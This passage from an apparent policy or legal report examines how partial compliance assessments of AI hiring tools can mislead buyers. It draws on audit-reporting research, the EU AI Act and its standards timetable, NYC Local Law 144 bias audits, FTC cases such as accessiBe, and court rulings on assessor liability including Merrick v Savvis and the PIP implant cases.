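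More recent work on the current auditor's report, which dates from 2016, has produced broadly similar results. Akther and colleagues surveyed 189 auditors, credit analysts and private investors in Bangladesh and concluded that the new report had narrowed the gap on auditors' general duties, on fraud and on what the report means, and to a lesser extent on whether a company can stay in business. However, all the analysts and investors read the new version, so the survey compares their views with those of auditors and cannot isolate the effect of the new wording.

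The same survey found a new gap over "other information", the parts of an annual report outside the accounts. The new auditor's report has a separate paragraph on the auditor's duties for these parts. Akther and colleagues classify this as a gap of deficient standards, meaning that users now reasonably wanted auditors to do more. Similarly, if a checker's report listed untested requirements, buyers might become less satisfied with the checker, which would look like a wider expectation gap in a survey even though their understanding had improved.

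### Warnings about one specific problem

The clearest evidence that a warning can affect decisions comes from German banking. In *The impact of changes to auditors' reporting and audit committee strength*, Höfmann, Pott and Quick (2023) gave 85 bank directors a description of an invented company that could not repay a bond without help from its parent. All the directors learned that the company had disclosed this in its own risk report. The auditor's report varied in whether it had a separate section drawing attention to the bond and warning of "significant doubt" about the company's survival, and in whether it had a general explanation of what management, the supervisory board and the auditor are each responsible for.

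Directors who saw the specific warning were less likely to lend to the company, recommend its shares or buy them. The general explanation made no significant difference. Sample size alone does not easily explain that result, because 44 directors saw the explanation and 41 did not, a slightly more even split than for the warning. Still, 85 directors is a small sample for an experiment with eight versions, and it could have missed a modest effect.

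The directors already knew about the bond from the company, so the warning contained almost nothing new. The auditor had repeated the fact under a separate heading. Höfmann and colleagues suggest that readers find a fact more credible when an auditor has confirmed it. If so, readers of the hiring program's assessment would find the statement that nobody had tested human oversight more credible from an independent assessor than from the supplier's own documents.

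A second experiment shows that readers understand a limit better when they have something to compare it with. Under the rules at the time, a limited assurance report had to contain statements contrasting it with reasonable assurance, but a reasonable assurance report did not have to mention limited assurance. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, varied which reports contained contrasting statements. Readers could not distinguish the two levels when neither kind of report had them. When only the limited reports had them, as the rules required, only readers who knew more about assurance could distinguish the levels. When both kinds had them, less informed readers could distinguish the levels too.

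This is encouraging because the wording helped the readers who needed it most. But it also means that one honest vendor may not be able to solve the problem alone. If one checker's report includes "50 of 100 requirements tested" and its competitors print only a percentage, an inexperienced buyer cannot tell whether 50 is unusually low. The experiment measured whether readers could tell two levels of assurance apart, and a reader could do that while still trusting both too much.

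### Disclaimers outside auditing

Research on other kinds of disclosure shows that a warning can also change how the person giving it behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people guess how much money was in jars of coins, with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high than if it was accurate. When this conflict of interest was disclosed, the advisers exaggerated more and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it, so the guessers ended up worse off than when it stayed hidden. One explanation is that advisers who have given fair warning feel freer to exaggerate. A vendor might likewise choose a bolder headline because the small print already qualifies it, although the experiment didn't test software vendors.

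Disclaimers aimed at consumers often fail too. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, reviewed 18 experiments and found that mandatory disclaimers increased confusion in all of them. In the 15 that covered perceptions, attitudes or decisions, the disclaimers either had no useful effect or did harm. Disclaimers may work better for corporate buyers, because people pay little attention to advertisements.

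Warnings on AI outputs are closer to the subject, although those outputs are usually answers rather than assessments. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic problems or asked them to estimate quantities from images. Participants answered once, saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer or one of two other measures against blind trust. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

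If a disclaimer makes a buyer trust every compliance score a little less, the buyer also discounts scores from suppliers whose checkers tested everything. This gives the buyer some protection against a bad purchase but doesn't help them find a good product.

### Lists, placement and training

Researchers have tested general disclaimers more than any alternative, and the results are mostly discouraging. The alternatives are a specific list of what was not tested, a statement right beside the score, and training for people who read the score. The evidence for each is more limited or less direct.

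The German bank experiment supports listing the untested requirements, since a specific warning worked there and a general explanation did not. Readers also clearly need such a list. In a 2012 American study included in Quick's review, Bedard and colleagues asked investors which parts of a company's published information an auditor had examined. Professionals did better than amateurs, but many in both groups believed that auditors had checked information outside the accounts when they had not. The hiring program's buyer likewise believes that the assessment covered requirements it did not test.

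None of these experiments tested a list of 50 items, though, and length could be a problem. Coram and Wang describe an eye-tracking study by Sirois, Bédard and Bera in which key audit matters drew readers' attention to the related parts of the accounts. When the auditor listed several, readers paid less attention to everything else. A vendor would probably do better to put the few most serious omissions first, such as human oversight in a program that ranks job applicants, and put the complete list in an appendix.

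Placing a statement such as "47 of 50 tests passed; 50 requirements not tested" beside the score should fix the first step, because readers see the limit along with the number. It does not guarantee that the other three are fixed. The nearest test in auditing is a 2008 experiment by Chong and Pflugrath, also described by Coram and Wang, which compared plain-language reports with the opinion at the beginning or at the end. Putting the opinion first reduced the differences between shareholders and auditors, but not significantly. The closest case in AI is the VERA dashboard, which flags substitute tests, but its designers did not separately test whether the flag prevents misreadings.

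Training works better than rewording, at least among students. In Quick's review, Irish students misunderstood audits much less after taking a course or module in auditing, and a study in Bangladesh also found that teaching reduced the gap. But American students still differed from professional auditors on many points after an auditing course, and in Bangladesh, lessons about accounting scandals gave some students unreasonable expectations of what auditors should catch. A study of Iranian bank loan officers found that those who knew more about accounting had a smaller gap, while years of experience made no difference. This suggests that buyers will not learn just by reading more reports.

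Most readers will never get as much training as a university course provides. Professional bodies offer lighter versions. ICAEW's *How the audit report is evolving* (2026) describes explainers for people who read audit reports and a planned writing guide for auditors. A company that buys AI systems can teach its readers more easily than a stock exchange with millions of investors can, because it may have only a handful of people who approve suppliers. It could teach them to ask how many requirements a checker tested, which ones it left out and whether it examined the product or only the underlying model. None of the training studies involved AI assessments, so any estimate of what an hour of such teaching would achieve is a guess.

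## How regulators treat partial assessments

Regulators differ in how they treat partial assessments. The European Union has given assessments legal effect, so that passing one counts towards compliance. New York City requires companies to carry out an assessment that covers only part of the problem. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has punished companies that claimed more for an assessment than the evidence supported.

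### When following a standard counts as compliance

The EU AI Act leaves many of its requirements vague, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write these standards at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a high-risk system built to such a standard meets the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". An authority can still show that a particular system breaks the law.

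According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only once the EU's Official Journal lists it. Before that, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act.

Suppose a harmonised standard covers 30 of the 100 requirements on the hiring program. A supplier that follows it gets the presumption for those 30 and has to justify the other 70 another way. Passing a compliance checker does not itself give the supplier the presumption, which depends on following the standard. If the checker tests only half of what the standard requires, its result is relevant to about 15 of the 100 requirements.

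The standards for the EU AI Act are taking effect one at a time. EN 18286, on quality management, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider organises its work. adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article about the draft, lists risk management, data, logs, human oversight and accuracy as topics for other standards. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft in mid-2026, with publication planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. A provider could therefore earn the presumption of conformity for quality management while its AI system has no working human override.

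Haste may also affect the first editions. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft AI standard with enough support at the consultation stage could skip the usual final vote. Comments from that consultation would wait for the next version, so a standard could come into use with known objections unresolved. The bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary, and the Commission's review should catch a standard that misstates the law.

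The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the "Digital Omnibus" (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). Two of its provisions limit partial credit. A system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, now counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but not its accuracy requirements, which are in the same article. The Omnibus also confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on them to demonstrate compliance. These codes include the one for general-purpose models that Prandi and colleagues compared with benchmarks.

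### Who carries out a conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must establish that the system meets the Act's requirements, using the conformity assessment procedure in Article 43. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Providers of biometric systems need an outside body if they haven't fully applied harmonised standards.

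No outside assessor therefore has to look at the hiring program. The supplier can put the checker's result in its file as evidence, but it signs for all 100 requirements, including the 50 the checker did not test. A buyer who takes the CE mark on such a program as proof of an independent inspection is mistaken, because the supplier assessed the program itself.

The Act is stricter about partial coverage when AI is part of a product that other EU safety laws regulate, such as a toy. Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by applying harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product counts as a high-risk AI system can use that option only if it has also applied standards, or official substitutes for them, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. A manufacturer that has covered only 90% of the requirements this way still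 has to use an outside assessor.

The EU's AI Act also requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees AI, to develop a questionnaire, "including through an automated tool", for deployers that must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. The questionnaire is meant to make that duty easier to meet, but the provision does not make a completed questionnaire proof that the assessment was sound.

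### The dates that now apply

The Omnibus postponed most of the duties that compliance checkers cover. The European Union cited late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on prohibited practices; the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
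| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of generated content by systems that were on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

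In December 2026, a score of "94% compliant" for a hiring program is mostly a forecast about duties that don't yet bind its supplier. If the supplier puts the program on the EU market before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design afterwards, the high-risk duties will not apply to it unless it is intended for public authorities. A buyer in 2028 could easily assume that an exempt program must meet the Act's full requirements.

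The amendments also made older checkers outdated. A tool that still uses the law as it stood in September 2025, when Tao and colleagues inspected their 12, would give August 2026 as the date for recruitment systems. It would also misstate Article 4, which used to require organisations to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The new version requires measures to support the development of AI literacy and expressly does not require organisations to guarantee any particular level, so a supplier could fail the old test and still comply with the current law.

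### State laws that reward following a framework

Some American states give legal credit for following the NIST AI RMF, although NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance with no pass mark. Texas does so in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as developing AI to discriminate unlawfully, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

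A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as through testing (including attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile, a supplement to the AI RMF, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

A partial tool result would probably not establish substantial compliance by itself. Much of the NIST framework concerns how an organisation assigns responsibility, sets its tolerance for risk and responds to problems, and software that tests a model's outputs cannot establish any of that. The statute doesn't define "substantially", so a company with a score of 94% could argue that it had substantially complied, but it would first have to show what the score covered.

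The defence based on testing has no such condition. If the supplier ran a checker that tested only half of a framework and it revealed a violation, the supplier could invoke the defence on the statute's plain wording. If the checker found no violation, the supplier could not use this defence, because it requires a discovery. Texas thus rewards companies for finding faults, which gives them a reason to use demanding tests, but it does not reward them for testing more of the framework.

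Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, set a stricter condition for its defence. A company had to discover the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, correct it, and otherwise comply with a recognised framework such as the NIST AI RMF. A partial checker could help find the violation, but the company would still need evidence that it complied with the rest of the framework. Colorado's legislature later postponed the Act from February to June 2026 and debated replacing it, so the original wording is useful as an example of how to design such a defence, but not as a guide to companies' current obligations.

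### New York City's bias audit

New York City requires an assessment that is partial by design. *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

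The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. The auditor divides the share of one group that the tool selects by the share of the group it selects most often. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. The following applicants to the hiring program are invented:

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
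|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 26 | 26% | 0.65 |

Comparing all women with all men gives a ratio of 0.88, and comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants gives 0.83. US federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so neither figure would attract attention. The 0.65 ratio appears only when the auditor combines sex and race, as the city's rules require.

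The rules set no minimum ratio, and an employer that publishes 0.65 can go on using the program as far as Local Law 144 is concerned, although other laws still ban discrimination. The audit also leaves out a great deal:

- Age, disability and other protected characteristics are not included, so a program that rejected everyone over 55 could get perfect ratios.
- The auditor does not have to check whether the program picks people who can do the job. A lottery would also give ratios close to 1.
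- Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.
- Human oversight, security and adjustments for disabled applicants are outside the audit altogether.

An auditor may also combine data from several employers, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose one employer's program shortlists 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, while another's shortlists 20 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. The women's shortlisting rate at the second employer is 0.50 times the men's. For both employers together it is 0.86 times the men's, and the second employer could publish only that figure.

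*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, objects to the name "bias audit" and uses "disparate impact audit" instead, because the audit measures one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups. The law itself created an expectation gap, since an applicant who reads that a program has had a bias audit could reasonably think that someone checked for bias based on age or disability.

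### How many employers complied

*Null Compliance* searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

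That discretion also affects which results become public. An employer with poor ratios has a reason to conclude that its tool is exempt, because publishing the ratios could invite a lawsuit. If many employers reason this way, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for enforcement, had the same difficulty. The New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's office called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the agency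 had found one. None of the 17 had yet been confirmed, and some may involve the same company.

According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. Its own review was therefore partial too, and a count of one violation could have reassured people who did not know the review was incomplete. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

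### The FTC's case against accessiBe

The FTC's case against accessiBe is a detailed example of a regulator punishing an exaggerated compliance claim. It concerns websites, not assessments of AI systems, and the product was supposed to fix faults rather than measure them. But the company promised that software alone could make a customer compliant with a technical standard.

accessiBe, founded in Israel in 2018, sells accessWidget, a plug-in that adjusts websites for people with disabilities. The standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which many countries use as the basis for their accessibility laws. It has three levels, and the middle one, AA, is the usual target. To reach it, a website must satisfy every relevant criterion at the lowest level and at AA. A site that fails a single one is not compliant, however many others it meets.

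According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company advertised that once a customer added one line of code, an adjustable menu would immediately meet about 30% of the requirements. Artificial intelligence would meet the remaining 70% within 48 hours, then rescan the site every 24 hours to keep it compliant. The service cost $490 a year for a website with fewer than 1,000 pages.

Manual tests of sites with the plug-in found many basic faults. Blind people use screen readers, which read pages aloud and rely on written descriptions of images. On one site, the description of a filet mignon was "gluten-free item". On another, the software described lemon-Dijon chicken on a white plate as "cooked food on green ceramic plate". Some visitors who couldn't use a mouse got stuck in a search box or a booking form. In a mortgage calculator, the screen reader announced the down payment as "text" instead of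 20%.

Automated checks miss problems such as inaccurate image descriptions because software can easily tell whether an image has a description but has more difficulty telling whether the description fits. The FTC cited accessibility experts who say that no automated tool can determine by itself whether a website meets the standard, and that people have to test it too. It also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they examined by hand.

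The company had disclosed some limits. Without extra services, the plug-in did not fix PDF files, audio or video, and it did not work on other companies' pages. But the FTC said any such statements were buried in the terms of service, blog posts or minor pages, far from the main claim.

The FTC also accused accessiBe of presenting paid articles as independent reviews. The company had paid one web design publication $1,900 for a review and approved the text before it ran.

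### What the order requires

accessiBe settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the FTC's *Decision and Order* final on 21 April 2025. For 20 years, the company may not claim that its automated products can make any website compliant with WCAG, or keep it compliant, unless the claim is not misleading and the company has adequate evidence at the time. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as reliable. The company may still advertise compliance if it can prove it.

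The order also has a section titled "Required Disclosure of Domain Limitations", in which "domain" means a web address. An online shop may send shoppers to another company's site to pay, and accessWidget will not fix that payment page unless the other company has installed it too. accessiBe must disclose this clearly and conspicuously before a customer owes it any money.

The notice requirement covers other domains but not PDF files, audio or video, although the FTC had complained about those too. They fall under the order's broader ban on misrepresenting any important limitation. The order is also less strict about where this notice goes than about where disclosures about paid reviewers go. Those disclosures must appear very near the claim, and a link or pop-up doesn't qualify. The notice about other domains only has to be hard to miss, easy to understand and shown before the purchase.

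accessiBe also had to pay $1 million, which the FTC could use for refunds. Its home page had claimed that 167,743 businesses trusted the product. If they were all paying customers, that comes to about $6 each. Several members of the public told the FTC that the sum was too small to deter anyone. In its replies, the FTC (2025) defended the settlement as comprehensive relief, pointing to the restrictions on future claims.

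Responding to the settlement, accessiBe disagreed with the allegations and described them as about endorsements and "caveats regarding WCAG conformance claims". This description understates the complaint, whose first count alleged that the central compliance claims were false, misleading or unsupported.

The order binds only accessiBe, and because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The order still indicates how the FTC might approach a compliance checker. A vendor that says its software makes a program compliant with the EU AI Act needs evidence about the whole Act, while one that says "the program passed 47 of 50 tests" needs evidence only about those 50 tests. accessWidget's customers were businesses, so the FTC does not limit this kind of protection to individual consumers.

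### Other cases about testing claims

The FTC has applied the same approach to testing products. Later in 2025 it finalised an order against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The company had advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC, independent testing found 53% on general text because the developers had built the tool to classify academic writing. Benchmark scores have a similar problem when people use a result from one kind of material to make claims about every kind.

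Shortly before it finalised its case against accessiBe, the FTC finalised one against DoNotPay over a product closer to a compliance checker. DoNotPay offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. The FTC alleged that the service did not work, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle this and other charges about its "robot lawyer".

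In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI for summarising hospital patients' records and advertised a very low rate of serious errors. The settlement required the company to explain what its accuracy figures meant and how it calculated them. A similar requirement for compliance checkers would make a vendor disclose that "94% compliant" meant passing 47 of 50 tests.

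These cases all involved claims that officials considered false or unsupported. A harder case would be a vendor that publishes an accurate list of its tests alongside a headline that most buyers misread. Under the FTC's usual approach, an advertisement can be deceptive because of its overall impression, even if each statement in it is true. To prove deception in such a case, the agency would need evidence of how buyers understand compliance scores, and there is very little.

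### Whether partial credit does more good than harm

The best argument for giving partial assessments legal weight is that complete ones take a long time to introduce. New York had a working rule on hiring tools in 2023. The EU chose to cover risk management, data, oversight and much else at once, and its duties for the same tools will not apply until December 2027, partly because the standards were late. In the meantime, applicants in New York can act on a published impact ratio of 0.65. A company that has hired an auditor and collected the data for one test can also run a second more cheaply.

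The opposing argument is that suppliers will direct their effort towards whatever earns credit. Suppose the hiring program's supplier spends 100 hours a year on fairness, 50 on race and sex and 50 on disability. A law then gives credit for testing for bias by race and sex. If the supplier adds 30 hours to that work without cutting the rest, applicants benefit. If it takes the 30 hours from its work on disability, the published ratios improve while disabled applicants fare worse, and the audit doesn't show the change. The studies of Local Law 144 counted audits and notices, so they can't show which happens more often.

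There were 18 audit reports from 391 employers, and the agency found one possible violation. These figures cast doubt on the claim that a legal requirement produces much testing by itself. They also mean the law had little chance to improve hiring tools or to distort the work on them. Better enforcement would increase both effects.

Much of the harm also depends on how far the credit extends. Article 40 sensibly limits the presumption to what a standard covers, but a buyer who sees only "conforms to EN 18286" still has to know that the standard is about quality management. New York's audit has a similarly narrow scope but a much broader name. The city could keep the same test, call it a race and sex selection audit, and require employers to list the main things it leaves out. These changes would cost almost nothing and would not reduce the incentive to test.

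Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has instead banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to notify people about the technology (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Employers there are responsible for discrimination that their tests missed, which gives them a reason to test for more than race and sex discrimination. But the law specifies no test, so a small employer trying to comply may well turn to a vendor that offers it a score.

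## How courts treat reliance on a partial assessment

The FTC could act against accessiBe without proving that any particular customer had relied on its claims. A buyer seeking compensation has more to prove. If the hiring program turns out to be unlawful and its buyer sues over the "94% compliant" score, the court will ask, in some form, whether the score was false or misleading, whether the defendant owed the buyer a duty of care, whether the buyer's reliance on the score was reasonable, and whether that reliance caused the loss.

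Courts ask these questions when deciding a claim for negligent misrepresentation, the usual claim when careless information causes someone to lose money. A fraud claim doesn't require a duty of care, but the buyer must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Scope statements and disclaimers affect the four questions differently.

| Question | What a scope statement can do | What a disclaimer can do |
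|---|---|---|
| Was the statement false or misleading? | Narrow the claim to something true, such as "47 of 50 tests passed" | Little, if the headline still gives the wrong impression |
| Did the assessor owe this reader a duty? | Show which decision the assessor had in mind | Refuse responsibility, or name the only people who may rely on the result |
| Was the reliance reasonable? | Tell the reader what still needs checking | Warn the reader not to rely on the result |
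| Did the reliance cause the loss? | Separate losses from tested and untested requirements | Support an argument that the buyer knew the risk and would have gone ahead anyway |

A statement can be accurate and still mislead. In *Dimmock v Hallett*, an English case from 1866, the seller of an estate described farms as let without mentioning that the tenants had given notice to leave. The court treated this as a misrepresentation. American courts also recognise misleading half-truths as a form of misrepresentation, so a vendor can't defend "94% compliant" just by proving that the program passed 47 of 50 tests.

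### Who can sue over a report written for someone else

The buyer can sue the supplier directly because the two dealt with each other. A claim against the checker's vendor or an outside assessor is harder because the buyer has no contract with either. Buyers tend to need that claim when the supplier has run out of money.

New York's highest court set a strict rule in *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931). Accountants had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer and supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders and others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. A lender that had relied on the certified figures sued. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because allowing it could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate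 class".

Cardozo did let the lender pursue its fraud claim. Accountants who certify a statement as true to their own knowledge, when they have no such knowledge, can be liable for fraud even if they believe the statement. That part of the ruling could matter to a vendor whose headline implies knowledge of requirements it never tested.

Many American states now follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law. Under this rule, an assessor owes a duty to the people it intends to inform and to any limited group it knows its client will pass the information to. The duty covers the transaction the assessor has in mind, or one much like it. The assessor doesn't need to know the readers' names, but it owes no duty to the much larger class of people who might foreseeably come across the report.

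In England, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) established that someone who takes on responsibility for information can owe a duty to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. An advertising agency asked, through its own bank, whether a client was creditworthy. The client's bank gave a favourable answer "without responsibility", and the agency lost about £17,000 when the client failed. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the agency because the bank had refused responsibility from the start.

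*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) limited auditors' duty of care to the purpose of the audit. Caparo took over an electronics company whose audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, then alleged that the company had really lost more than £400,000. The Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the law requires audits to help shareholders supervise a company's managers, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. The auditors could foresee investors using the accounts, but that was not enough to create a duty.

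On that reasoning, a vendor runs little risk if its checker is for the supplier's engineers and the supplier forwards the score on its own initiative. A vendor that provides a badge for the supplier's sales page runs more risk, because the badge is meant to persuade buyers.

### Legal limits on disclaimers

The bank in *Hedley Byrne* escaped liability by disclaiming responsibility. In 1977 the UK Parliament made that harder with the Unfair Contract Terms Act. Under the Act, a business can't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. For other losses from negligence, it can rely on a contract term or notice only if it proves that the wording is reasonable. The Act also covers wording that tries to stop a duty from arising at all, so a firm can't avoid the reasonableness test by rephrasing its disclaimer. Since 2015 a separate law has covered consumers, and the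 Act now matters mainly between businesses.

The Lords applied the test in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989). A surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and missed that a chimney had lost its support. The buyer relied on the report, which contained a disclaimer, and the chimney later collapsed. The Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable after considering the parties' bargaining power, whether the buyer could practically have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the task was, and who could better bear or insure the loss. They suggested the answer might differ for commercial property or very expensive houses. A small employer buying its first hiring program would therefore have a better case than a corporation with its own lawyers.

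New York courts distinguish general from specific disclaimers. In *Danann Realty v. Harris* (1959), a buyer claimed that a seller had lied about a building's running costs. The contract stated that the buyer was not relying on anything the seller had said about expenses, and this defeated the fraud claim. A general clause would not have. Courts make an exception for facts that only the other side knows. In a compliance assessment, "This result does not establish legal compliance" is a general disclaimer, and a list of the untested requirements is a specific one. If a vendor withholds that list, the buyer can argue that the exception applies.

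### A security certificate marked "Not for redistribution"

In *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al* (2010), the US District Court for the District of Arizona applied section 552 to an assessor whose result had reached a bank. Merrick handled card payments for about 125,000 merchants and refused to let CardSystems process any of those payments until CardSystems was certified under Visa's security standard. CardSystems hired Savvis to assess it. In June 2004 Savvis reported that CardSystems' security was sufficient and recommended that Visa recognise the company as in "Full Compliance". Visa did so, and Merrick then let CardSystems process payments.

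In May 2005, CardSystems told Merrick that it had been hacked. The hackers may have compromised up to 40 million card accounts. Investigators found that CardSystems had been storing unencrypted card data for more than five years, which violated the standard. Merrick claimed $16 million in losses, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Liability for Data Security Auditors* (2009).

Savvis asked the court to reject Merrick's claims before hearing any evidence, so the judge had to take the bank's allegations as true. Savvis argued that Merrick was just one of many banks that might one day see the report. It added that every page carried the words "CONFIDENTIAL", "Prepared for CardSystems" and "Not for redistribution".

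The judge let the case continue. Merrick had adequately alleged that it belonged to a limited group of banks (seven, according to its lawyers) and that Savvis intended the report to influence their decisions about CardSystems. The stamp did not settle the matter at this stage, partly because evidence might show how people in the business normally used such reports. Savvis also had not addressed how the stamp applied if CardSystems was Merrick's agent, as Merrick alleged.

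The same court had earlier dismissed negligence claims from Cumis, an insurer of credit unions that issued cards. Savvis had told the credit unions only what it had told every other participant in the Visa and MasterCard systems. One certificate could therefore create a duty to a bank that was waiting for it, but not to card issuers across the system.

The ruling did not decide whether Savvis had been careless. Merrick's complaint was about false passes rather than a narrow scope, since Savvis had recommended a finding of full compliance when the alleged faults already existed. A vendor that tested 16 of 40 requirements could argue that it never vouched for the whole framework, but a "100%" headline would weaken that argument.

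### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

In the breast implant cases, the certifier did not usually check the contents of the product. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of silicone implants. To sell them in the EU, it needed a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state authorises to assess products. It chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004, but did not certify the gel in each implant.

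From October 2002, PIP used a different silicone gel from the one in its approved file. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Patients and distributors turned to TÜV for compensation.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received the implants in Germany, sought €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the substitution. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it has evidence that a device may break the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that notified bodies take part in the process to protect the people who use the devices, but left the conditions under which these bodies must pay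 compensation to national law.

A French court found against TÜV in 2013, but National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that by 2015 all the German courts that had dealt with the implants had found it not liable.

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), upheld a finding that TÜV had failed in its duties. The implant maker PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP hid its purchases of unapproved gel but did not falsify its records of approved gel purchases, and TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. The judges accepted that the mismatch was an obvious warning sign and that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud. TÜV had argued that its job was to check samples, and that comparing purchases of one gel with output of one product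 was complex and it had no reason to do so.

In a second judgment on the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) agreed with a Paris appeal court that TÜV could not use its sampling method as an excuse when serious problems kept recurring. In both judgments, the court sent part of the dispute to the appeal court in Lyon because the lower courts had contradicted themselves about when TÜV's liability began.

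The second judgment also shows how a claimant can succeed without having read a certificate. The judges accepted that the CE mark inspires confidence in users, even outside the EU, because it is meant to assure them that the product has gone through strict checks. On causation, they accepted that sales would have stopped in September 2006 if TÜV had done its job. The patients' claims therefore depended on the implants staying on the market, not on anyone misreading TÜV's paperwork.

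TÜV disputes its liability. Its lawyer said the 2021 Paris ruling contradicted both the EU court and a January 2021 decision by the Versailles appeal court (*Prothèses mammaires PIP*, Le Quotidien du Médecin). The Cour de cassation has since kept to its position. In *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) cite two further rulings from 2024 under which the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have revealed the defect.

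An AI assessor could face a similar problem if its own evidence contradicts its result. Suppose the hiring program's supplier says that recruiters regularly overrule the rankings, but the logs it uploads show no changes in 30,000 applications. A human assessor with both documents would have a warning sign that a checker reading only the questionnaire would miss. The checker's vendor also doesn't have the legal duties to users that a notified body has. There may be no equivalent of TÜV to sue either, since the supplier can assess its own program.

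### A credit rating that reached local councils

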